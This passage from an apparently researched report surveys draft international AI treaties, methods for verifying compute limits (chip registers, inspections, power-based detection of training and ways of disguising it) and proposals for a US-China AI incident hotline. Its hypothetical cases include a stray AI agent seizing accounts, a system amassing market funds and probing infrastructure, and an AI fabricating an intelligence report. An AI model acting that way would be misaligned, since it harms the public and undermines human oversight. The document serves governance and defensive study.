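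Miotti lets each country decide how to regulate AI below the banned level, and gives outside audits and numerical risk assessments as examples. Each government must regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the cap, and for cutting off access to a dangerous model. The draft includes a hotline between leaders for AI threats to global security. Governments must report evidence of dangerous development, suspected violations and "any other issue posing a threat to global security". This threshold for notification is very broad, and each government would decide for itself what met it, as under the 1971 accidents agreement.

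Drafts that permit large models under supervision need a rule on who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, would require developers of models below the ban's threshold to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as builders of other hazardous technologies do. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, instead expects that governments will have to be convinced that a model is dangerous. He suggests tests that could convince them, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a biological weapon.

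Who bears the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, which is often the case now. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If the developer must prove safety, an honest one may have to admit that it can't, which turns the licensing rule into a ban. If the regulator must prove danger instead, a risky model can go ahead because the right test does not exist.

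Scholefield and colleagues would have auditors test the model, check whether a thief could steal its weights, and examine how the company manages risk, much as nuclear inspectors interview staff about attitudes to safety. The security and management checks would give a government some grounds for a decision even when the model tests are inconclusive. A company with poor security could fail the audit even if its model did well in the tests.

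### GPT-4 and Grok-3 under the drafts

Two well-known models show how much the drafts differ. By rough outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training xAI's Grok-3 (2025) took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Draft | GPT-4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Banned, including its use | Banned, including its use |
| Bilge's TAISC | Joint laboratory only | Banned |
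| Trager and colleagues | Legal under certified national rules | Legal under certified national rules |
| PauseAI | Needs safety evaluations | Needs safety evaluations |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Depends on its assessed risk | Depends on its assessed risk |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits, if the parties set the threshold at 10²⁵ or lower | Audits, if the parties set the threshold at 10²⁶ or lower |
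| Scher and colleagues | No new run of this size; the existing model stays legal | No new run of this size; the existing model stays legal |

Miotti's draft and the draft by Scher and colleagues both set their ban at 10²⁴. Miotti's prohibits possessing and using a model above that limit, so companies would have to withdraw services that many millions of people rely on. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cause less disruption because it mainly restricts training, but a criminal could run a model from stolen weights without breaking the training limit.

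GPT-4 is estimated to fall just below TAISC's ban threshold. If the estimate is more than a quarter too low, the model is over the threshold, but outsiders cannot determine whether it is without the developer's records.

### Why the limit would have to fall

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. A treaty that wanted to hold capability constant would have to lower its threshold at the same rate. If the threshold starts at *T* and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *n* years it should be

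*T* ÷ *g*ⁿ

The table starts from 10²⁴ FLOP and uses the threefold estimate and a faster, sixfold rate.

| Years after the start | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

The threshold drops below 10²² FLOP after about four years and two months at the threefold rate, or about two years and seven months at the sixfold rate. By then, the sixteen chips that Scher and colleagues leave unsupervised could train, in a week, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, so inspectors would have to look for machines that fit in an ordinary office.

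If the parties left the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP instead, developers could gradually match larger models without breaking it. Matching GPT-4, which is twenty times over the limit, would take about 2.7 years at the threefold rate and 1.7 years at the sixfold rate. Matching Grok-3 would take 5.6 or 3.4 years. This assumes that efficiency improves equally for models of every size, which may not be true. But the Chinese company DeepSeek has already done something similar. It trained its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in 2025, with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4.

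Miotti's draft would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. It does not say how they would decide on a new one, and by each meeting the old limit would be three or six times too loose. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work on thresholds Scholefield and colleagues cite, think revisions might be needed every couple of months. Even revisions that frequent could come too late after a sudden advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven alone.

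Scher and colleagues would restrict research to try to stop the efficiency gains themselves. In the variant from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the restricted topics include better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train one model on many scattered computers. Governments would closely monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and the list covers a lot of ordinary computer science. But their reasoning is sound if the aim is to stop progress for decades, because a limit on computation alone gives researchers a strong incentive to find a way around it.

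### Compute as a measure of risk

The broader objection is that compute is a poor indicator of danger. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, points out that scaling laws describe past observations and are not laws of nature. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could do more harm than a large one that writes marketing copy. Newer systems also improve their answers by doing more computation each time someone uses them, which a training threshold doesn't count.

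The alternatives to training compute are harder to use. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, mostly follows training compute anyway. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. Everyone would like to regulate capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. If a treaty is meant to guard against the model itself, testing it after training may be too late.

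Defenders reply that compute is an "initial filter" for choosing which models deserve a closer look. This is a good defence of the drafts by Trager, Scholefield and their colleagues, under which the developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold faces some paperwork and an audit. It is a weaker defence of a ban, which would prevent the harmless model from being built. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, which helps, but their technical body would still have to judge risk case by case.

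Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoid the problem by writing levels of risk into the treaty and leaving scientists to decide which models belong at each level. These levels would go out of date more slowly than a numerical limit. But they admit that methods for assessing risk are at an early stage, and two governments could interpret a word such as "tolerable" very differently. A FLOP limit is crude, but an inspector can check whether a developer has exceeded it.

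### Who decides, and who is left out

Scher and colleagues give an Executive Council the final say on moving the threshold, granting exceptions and judging suspected violations. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it.

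The variant has a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each has one vote and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States and China could be outvoted even if both opposed a change. Other countries would find this fairer, but the United States and China would be much less likely to sign, and without them the treaty would not cover most frontier development.

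The ozone treaties use a voting rule that falls between a veto and a simple majority. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on substances it already covers by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds even those who voted against it. Governments accepted this partly because the vote must also reflect the interests of both richer and poorer countries. An AI treaty could use a similar rule to change its FLOP threshold and still require ratification for new kinds of restriction.

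Critics also fear that a treaty would freeze one country's lead in AI. Americans may think that it gives away theirs, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". But their draft keeps existing models legal, so the companies that are ahead when it takes effect would keep their best products, though they could not build on them. A Chinese negotiator could object to the same rule because it would hold Chinese companies in second place. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The lead that a treaty would freeze is therefore fairly small, and it matters less if neither side may extend it.

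The complaint is more serious for all other countries. A country that hopes to build its own large models would have to ask two rivals for permission. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides the five states that may have nuclear weapons from all the others, and India has always refused to join on those terms. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose further protocols on sharing AI's economic benefits, which might make the limits easier to accept. Countries that might lose from sharing are most willing to promise it before there is anything to share, when the promise requires little of them.

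The new institution could also become too powerful itself. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, Bilge, and *Taking control* all propose a joint international laboratory, and some of these plans would allow no other organisation to train the most advanced models. This would end the race between companies, but if the laboratory produced a model far better than any other, control of the laboratory would be extremely valuable. A political council on which large countries bargain over seats might not be a safe owner.

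Scher and colleagues' draft does not set up such a laboratory, though a jointly monitored project might follow once the danger had passed. Under their plan, officials would track chips and question researchers, which raises a separate concern about surveillance. They reply that on the present course, between one and ten people might come to control a superintelligence. That comparison favours the treaty if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or impossible, the surveillance is a real drawback with little benefit to offset it.

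Scholefield and colleagues would divide the power among national institutes. This is probably safer, but an institute may get full access only to models developed by companies in its own country. The Chinese government would then have to trust an American institute's report on an American model, and vice versa. The proposal by Trager and colleagues has the same problem, because its international body examines a country's regulators and those regulators examine the companies.

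### Why a country would join

A government that stays outside a treaty can attract companies that want to avoid its rules. The Montreal Protocol is the usual model for dealing with this. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They later stopped selling CFCs to those countries and buying products from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for new equipment. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

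Trager and colleagues apply the idea to AI, proposing a scheme under which countries that pass an international review would ban imports whose supply chains include AI from countries that fail it. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares the scheme to international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime, which set standards for national regulators. A country with lax aviation safety, for example, can find its airlines unwelcome abroad.

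The import ban would be difficult to enforce. A customs laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but it can't tell whether a car's engineers used an unlicensed model. The ozone negotiators faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics. In 1993 they concluded that a ban on such imports from non-members was not feasible. A ban on AI services that foreign companies sell directly would be easier to enforce and would still hurt non-members.

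Chips are a closer match for CFCs, because few companies can make the best ones. Under the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members, and would normally approve chip sales to each other. This would give most countries a strong reason to join. It might even attract China, whose access to advanced American chips the United States has restricted since 2022, although the draft does not promise easy access to chip-making machines. The incentive would weaken if non-members learned to make good chips themselves.

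Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and many governments, including those of the United States and China, do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

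The ozone treaty had an important advantage over AI treaties because chemical companies already had substitutes for CFCs in development and could expect to profit from selling them. Nobody sells a safe substitute for a frontier model, and a government that gave up training one would also give up possible military and economic advantages. Trade measures can make joining a treaty more attractive than staying out for a country that wants to use AI, but they are unlikely to persuade a country that believes it can win the race to develop it.

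For such a country, the variant allows "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, members may sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. Other members agree not to treat this as aggression. A state that never signed has made no such promise, and under general treaty law the text cannot take away its rights. If that state had nuclear weapons, an attack could start a nuclear war. The threat might deter small states, but large ones seem unlikely to believe it, and it seems dangerous if they do.

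### Starting and leaving

Miotti's treaty enters into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it. This would be quick, but any two countries could bring it into force. The Montreal Protocol is a better guide, because it needed at least eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it covered. An AI treaty could likewise wait for members that held, say, two-thirds of the world's AI chips. The United States would then have close to a veto over whether the treaty took effect, but a treaty without it would achieve little.

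Both Miotti and the variant let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, wording from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea used that treaty's clause in 2003 to announce its departure and later tested a nuclear weapon. Miotti requires six months' notice, which a state could spend preparing to start training on the day its obligations ended.

The variant requires a twelve-month withdrawal period, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from the country or let inspectors disable them. This formally closes the loophole, but a government that is leaving to build a larger model is unlikely to comply, and members would again have to choose between accepting its refusal and using force. The strict exit terms may also discourage countries from joining.

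### One treaty, a framework or a club

A single strict treaty is the most direct choice. Everyone accepts the same limits at the same time, so no country has to restrain its companies and hope that others will follow. Scher and colleagues think such a treaty is necessary because a superintelligence built in any country would threaten people worldwide. But the parties must agree on the whole package, so a dispute about one part, such as research restrictions, can delay the rest. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations in stages.

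A framework convention lets governments sign what they already agree on. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose settling shared objectives first, then giving priority to a protocol on public safety while talks on harder subjects continue. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal scholars whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, add that a single convention could prevent a patchwork of unconnected treaties. They warn that such a convention could also be too vague, and recommend naming the protocols and their deadlines at the outset.

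The Montreal Protocol's binding limits entered into force less than four years after governments adopted the ozone convention. The Kyoto Protocol's national targets, the first binding ones under the 1992 climate convention, took nearly thirteen years. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 60 over the first period and more than a million over the second. A framework convention is suitable for frontier AI only if the safety protocol follows almost immediately.

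The remaining option is a club that begins with a few countries and grows. PauseAI would start with the United States and China and then bring in the European Union, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety protocol before others. Fewer governments have to agree, and the members can put pressure on the rest. Suppose that an outsider gains *G* from its looser rules and would lose *T* if the whole world stopped trading with it in AI-related goods. If members account for a share *s* of that trade, the outsider does better to join when

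*s* × *T* > *G*

If *G* is 3 and *T* is 10, both invented values, an outside state joins once the club covers more than 30 per cent of the trade. Each new member then raises the pressure on those still outside. A club of small states might never pass 30 per cent, while the United States and China together could do so on the first day.

Some researchers think all of these options are unrealistic for now. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, for example, favour a looser network of voluntary standards, declarations and existing organisations, from which a treaty might grow later. This would at least produce something soon, and common definitions and tests would save time in any later negotiation. However, the network would not stop a company or government determined to go ahead.

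Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, developers in another country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. The two governments would have that long to persuade or pressure other countries to join, while each also tried to make sure that the other had really stopped.

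## How compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to stop large training runs, each would want to know how many advanced AI chips the other has, where they are and what they are doing. A hotline can open without such proof, but a limit on training would probably not last without it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

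- The country has no hidden data centres, and no scattered collection of chips large enough to matter.
- Its known data centres have done no large job that it failed to declare.
- The jobs it declared took place as it described them.
- Those jobs kept to the rules.

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. For example, it could open many data centres to inspectors and train a banned model in one it kept secret.

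### How many chips a banned run needs

The size of the forbidden run largely determines how hard it is to find. Assume that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at most, and that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip then performs

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The power figures in the table are based on 100,000 H100s drawing about 130 megawatts (MW), an estimate from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

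| Size of the 90-day run | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 | about 42 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,200 | about 4 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 320 | about 0.4 MW |

Inspectors looking for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have a fairly short list of buildings to check, because only about 500 data centres in the world can draw more than 10 MW, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit in any of tens of thousands of data centres. It would take 320 chips for 90 days, or about 80 chips for a year. Several of the draft treaties ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes them much harder to police than a treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

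### What is ready and what is not

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to design and put in place. They have low confidence in most of these figures, which assume political will as strong as that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Method | Development time | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and financial records | Under 1 year | Who owns the chips and where they are |
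| Satellites and power-grid analysis | Under 1 year | Little beyond what intelligence agencies already look for |
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | The equipment and layout of data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Under 1 year | Anything employees know, unless the parties restrict the questions |
| Limits on connections between chips | Under 1 year | The design of the network, but no code |
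| Joint monitoring of gates | Under 2 years | What goes in and out |
| Comparing power use with a recorded baseline | Under 2 years | Code, while inspectors make the recording |
| Re-running samples of declared work | 1–5 years | Models, code and data, if the secure site leaks |
| Chips that prove their location | 2–4 years | The general location of each chip |
| Tamper-proof monitoring hardware | 2–5 years | Code and data, if the hardware has a flaw |

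### Records and satellites

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Officials could register each new chip as it leaves the factory and update the register whenever the chip changes hands. They could check the register against customs declarations and bank transfers to confirm what crossed the border and what the buyer paid for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists such document checks as one way to trace exported chips to their final location.

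Sellers can forge documents, although forgery on this scale would need help from accountants and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. The millions of older chips that companies bought before anyone kept a register are a bigger problem. A government may also worry that an enemy could use the register as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

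Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, and infrared images may show the steady heat of one in use. These images can't show whether a building contains AI chips or ordinary computers, and may not even distinguish a data centre from another industrial building. Electricity records help identify the largest sites, but a government could build its own power supply. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, several times what 32,000 H100 chips need. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres.

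### Inspectors on site

Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, compare the serial numbers of a sample of chips with the register and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also considers video tours in which a remote auditor tells the camera operator where to go. These save travel but still show outsiders the inside of the building.

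Inspectors could not visit every site all the time, so they would choose at random. Suppose that a country declares 100 sites, that two are breaking the rules, and that inspectors visit 20 and recognise any violation they see. The chance that they miss both is

(80 ÷ 100) × (79 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.64

Inspectors therefore have about a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two violating sites. If they choose sites at random again in each of four rounds, and both sites keep breaking the rules throughout, the chance rises to 1 − 0.64⁴, or about 83 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation at the sites they visit. If they recognise a violation only half the time, the chance is 19 per cent in one round and 57 per cent over four.

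With one round of inspections every three months, a 90-day training run could be over before the second round. To reach 83 per cent, inspectors would have to fit four rounds, or 80 visits, into those 90 days. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. Between visits, inspectors would have to rely mostly on cameras, along with monitors at the gates who check what goes in and out. If the banned run is at a site missing from the list, inspectors cannot draw that site, however many visits they make.

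Counting chips doesn't show what they have computed. To find out, inspectors need to ask the people who run the chips or measure what the chips do.

### People who know

Training a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed more than 1,200 for its Gemini models. Under a whistleblower programme, inspectors would regularly meet employees in person, so a worried engineer would not need to arrange a secret meeting. Governments could offer rewards for true reports, but Scher and colleagues note that a country might see this as paying its citizens to betray it. Interviews also put pressure on employees who don't want to talk, because they would all have to tell the same false story convincingly.

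These methods need no new technology and could expose cheating on any of the four claims, including a hidden site. They work less well against a government that uses a small, carefully chosen team and keeps it under surveillance. The team could be even smaller if AI takes over more of the engineering. Nobody can predict how likely a whistleblower is to come forward, so inspectors could not treat silence as proof of compliance.

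### Measuring what the chips do

A treaty would probably allow inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests, while restricting large training runs. Both use the same basic arithmetic, but a large training run requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can handle inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing data centres into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

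Slowing the links between groups of chips works better with a high compute threshold. On the assumptions above, 128 H100s would take about 62 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a cheater would have to link many groups. The same 128 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months with no outside connection. The slow links would also hamper permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

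Power use can also help show what a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software distinguished training from inference and from work unrelated to AI with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. One type of disguise lowered its detection rate to between 48 and 88 per cent, but a second test raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

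Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current of a single H200 chip while it did permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different. With this method, an inspector does not have to guess how a cheat might disguise training. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples of hidden training, and found all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had mixed in with inference, typically after three seconds.

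The method gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a data centre with 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore single alarms and respond only when many chips trigger alarms at once, as they would during a large training run. The experiment has not shown how well this would work, because it used one chip and a small model. The method can also fail if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the baseline, because the monitor can then classify training as normal and miss it later without any sign of a fault.

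Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from the power use of a whole data centre, which needs far fewer meters. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Only one of the eight forms of disguise they tested worked. Its strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result. This helps, but is probably not enough by itself to deter a government, since Scher and Thiergart want checks that would make a banned run take more than 100 times as long.

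### Re-running declared work

Inspectors could use power readings to tell roughly what kind of work a chip is doing. To check that a declared training run happened, they could repeat parts of it. The developer would keep its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick short stretches at random, start from one saved copy, run the declared steps and check whether the result matches the next copy. They would also check that the model began from random numbers, because a developer could otherwise divide a large banned run into several small ones that each looked legal.

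Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a share *f* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, whether there are a million records or a billion. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies this principle to inference, the running of a trained model. Computers often round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so a cheat could pass off a false result as a rounding error. The paper's method reproduces the original result exactly, and the checking needs only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the data centre.

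Re-running declared jobs does not reveal work that the developer left undeclared. To rule out such work, inspectors would have to show that the declared jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were running. The totals rarely match exactly, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a developer could claim this kind of overhead to explain time spent on something else.

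The method also requires the developer to hand over its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing the checks in a data centre that both sides can guard. The inspecting country would supply and operate the computers so it could trust the results. The inspected country would control the building and let out only a little information, ideally just whether the run passed. Scher and Thiergart think such a data centre could take up to six years to develop. It might be quicker to use existing chips and have inspectors live on site with little outside contact, but governments would have to accept more risk.

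### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could eventually do much of the checking. To prove its location, a chip would answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

A more ambitious option is a chip that would produce a signed record of the code and data it had used. Some Nvidia chips already have an early form of this technology, which can run a program while hiding its contents from the chip's owner. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current versions do not work across several AI chips, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Their security is also doubtful. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own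 and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. If a hardware flaw could not be repaired, the parties might have to replace every affected chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Engineers could leave the AI chip's design unchanged and put a small, secure processor beside it, in a sealed box that disables the chip if anyone tampers with the box. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would sit farther from the chips and record the data passing between a cluster of them and the outside world. The device is still a design, and it does not cover undeclared chips.

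Hardware that can block forbidden jobs could prevent violations as well as detect them. This gives governments another reason to worry, because whoever controls the permissions might be able to shut down another country's AI in a crisis. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce the danger, but each would still have to trust that no one had built in a secret way around the rule.

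### What nuclear inspectors do

Baker and colleagues based their four claims on an IAEA framework. Under nuclear safeguards, states declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations with visits and tamper-evident cameras. They also examine a plant's design during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and such inspections would be just as useful in a new data centre. The agency investigates violations but does not punish them, though it can report them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against itself.

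Inspectors who check only what a state declares can miss a secret programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected declared sites in Iraq throughout the 1980s while the government worked on a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The agency has also often relied on tips from national intelligence services. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would likewise keep their own means of checking compliance.

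US-Soviet arms control provides a precedent for closer monitoring. From 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched those of one in Utah. Each side learned what left the other's factory without seeing how it was made. This arrangement could also work at a chip factory or a data centre.

Chips are harder to track than missiles or nuclear material. They are small, look much like other computer parts and emit no radiation. An inspector can sometimes find particles of enriched uranium in a building long after the work has stopped, but a chip looks the same after training a banned model. The amount of computation that matters also changes over time. The IAEA has for decades used 8 kilograms as the amount of plutonium that could make a bomb, while the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The main advantage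 in checking an AI treaty is that few factories make the best chips.

### Could the checks be ready in time?

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement "even if it is needed very soon", if they let inspectors in. They argue that access can make up for missing technology. If nobody has built a chip that both sides trust, inspectors can read the code. In an emergency, a government could switch off its AI chips and let inspectors confirm that they were drawing no power, though this would also stop useful services. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods. They say governments could probably evade these methods until research makes substantial progress, but think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance sooner.

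Sceptics can reply that rival governments will refuse such access. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the code and models could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Without access, the checks would depend on technology that is years away, and more efficient software would make them harder in the meantime. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 32,000 H100s today would need about 130 after five years. Tamper-proof hardware that took five years to develop would have to help find a few racks of machines instead of a large building.

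Distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, makes violations harder to detect because a violator could use many small sites. A good register of chips would help, since it would cover chips at any site. It would be less useful for detecting prohibited research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that a small, secret data centre might escape monitoring and be used to develop more efficient methods, which would make secret training easier.

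Both sides have a good case, partly because they may be thinking of different limits. Records, satellites, inspectors and employees would together make it hard to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. They would not reliably find a run of 10²⁴ FLOP unless governments first traced most of the chips already sold, and no method in the table is certain to do that. Baker and colleagues accept that no check can hold AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They suggest using the time gained by checks to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

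Even good checks will produce ambiguous results, such as an unexplained rise in power use or missing chips. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, and demand a temporary shutdown of the chips if doubts remain. A 90-day training run leaves little time for these steps if the first question has to go through an embassy.

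## Designs for an AI incident hotline, 2024–2026

An inspector with a question about missing chips and a government with a stray AI agent on its networks both need a faster channel than an embassy. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. They were still developing it in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Most of the detailed proposals for what such a hotline should carry and who should answer it come from researchers outside government.

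### What the line would carry

In the hospital case, A and B could use the line for five purposes.

| Purpose | What one government would tell or ask the other |
|---|---|
| Warn of an accident | One of our laboratories has lost track of an agent, and it may reach your networks. |
| Disown an apparent attack | The traffic at your hospital comes from a failed test that no official here ordered. |
| Ask for clarification | We see hostile traffic from your country. Do you know what it is? |
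| Help with containment | These are the servers the agent is using and the accounts it has taken over. |
| Organise a joint response | A thief in a third country is running a stolen model. Can you shut down the servers on your side? |

A request for clarification may be useful even when nothing has happened. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, because of an intelligence report that an AI system had made up. An officer who doubted such a report could use the hotline to ask about it.

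A joint response demands the most, because both governments have to act as well as talk. Ruhl imagines a laboratory in a third country training a very advanced system that starts amassing money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China notices and calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to respond. They could freeze the trading accounts, block the traffic and ask cloud companies to switch off servers, but only if officials in each country already have the legal power.

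### Rules borrowed from the sea

The early proposals were about weapons. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would adapt the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to drones and uncrewed ships. Governments would agree on how these systems should behave when they meet, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and let their militaries consult each other, possibly over a hotline.

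Rules of conduct suit autonomous systems because other countries can observe behaviour, such as whether a drone keeps its distance from a ship, even when they cannot read the code. Horowitz and Scharre also point to prize law, the old rules on capturing ships in wartime, which governed captains acting alone at sea. They think the best rules are self-enforcing because breaking them hurts the side that does it. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives its enemy a reason to fight to the death. But prize law collapsed in the First World War because submarines could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack.

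The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, suggested a similar agreement. It opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because it expected Russia and China not to keep their promises, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. But it worried about unintended escalation and wanted the United States to discuss AI and crisis stability with both countries. It hoped these talks would lead to a permanent dialogue on confidence-building measures.

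A later study, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) by Tom Shugart, looked at which rules the other side could check. It lists a drone's position, movements, markings and radio broadcasts as checkable. It is much harder to tell whether a person or a program is steering, or what the drone will do if someone shoots at it. The other side therefore can't directly confirm the most important fact about a stray drone, that nobody controls it.

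Shugart recommends an agreed signal to show that a drone is out of control. Ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights, one above the other. A navy could fake the drone signal to get an armed drone close to a rival's ship, but the rival might treat an uncontrolled drone as a hazard and disable it.

Few people had worked on these questions before. The fund that Ruhl manages at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study them. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant at the resulting workshop thought people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

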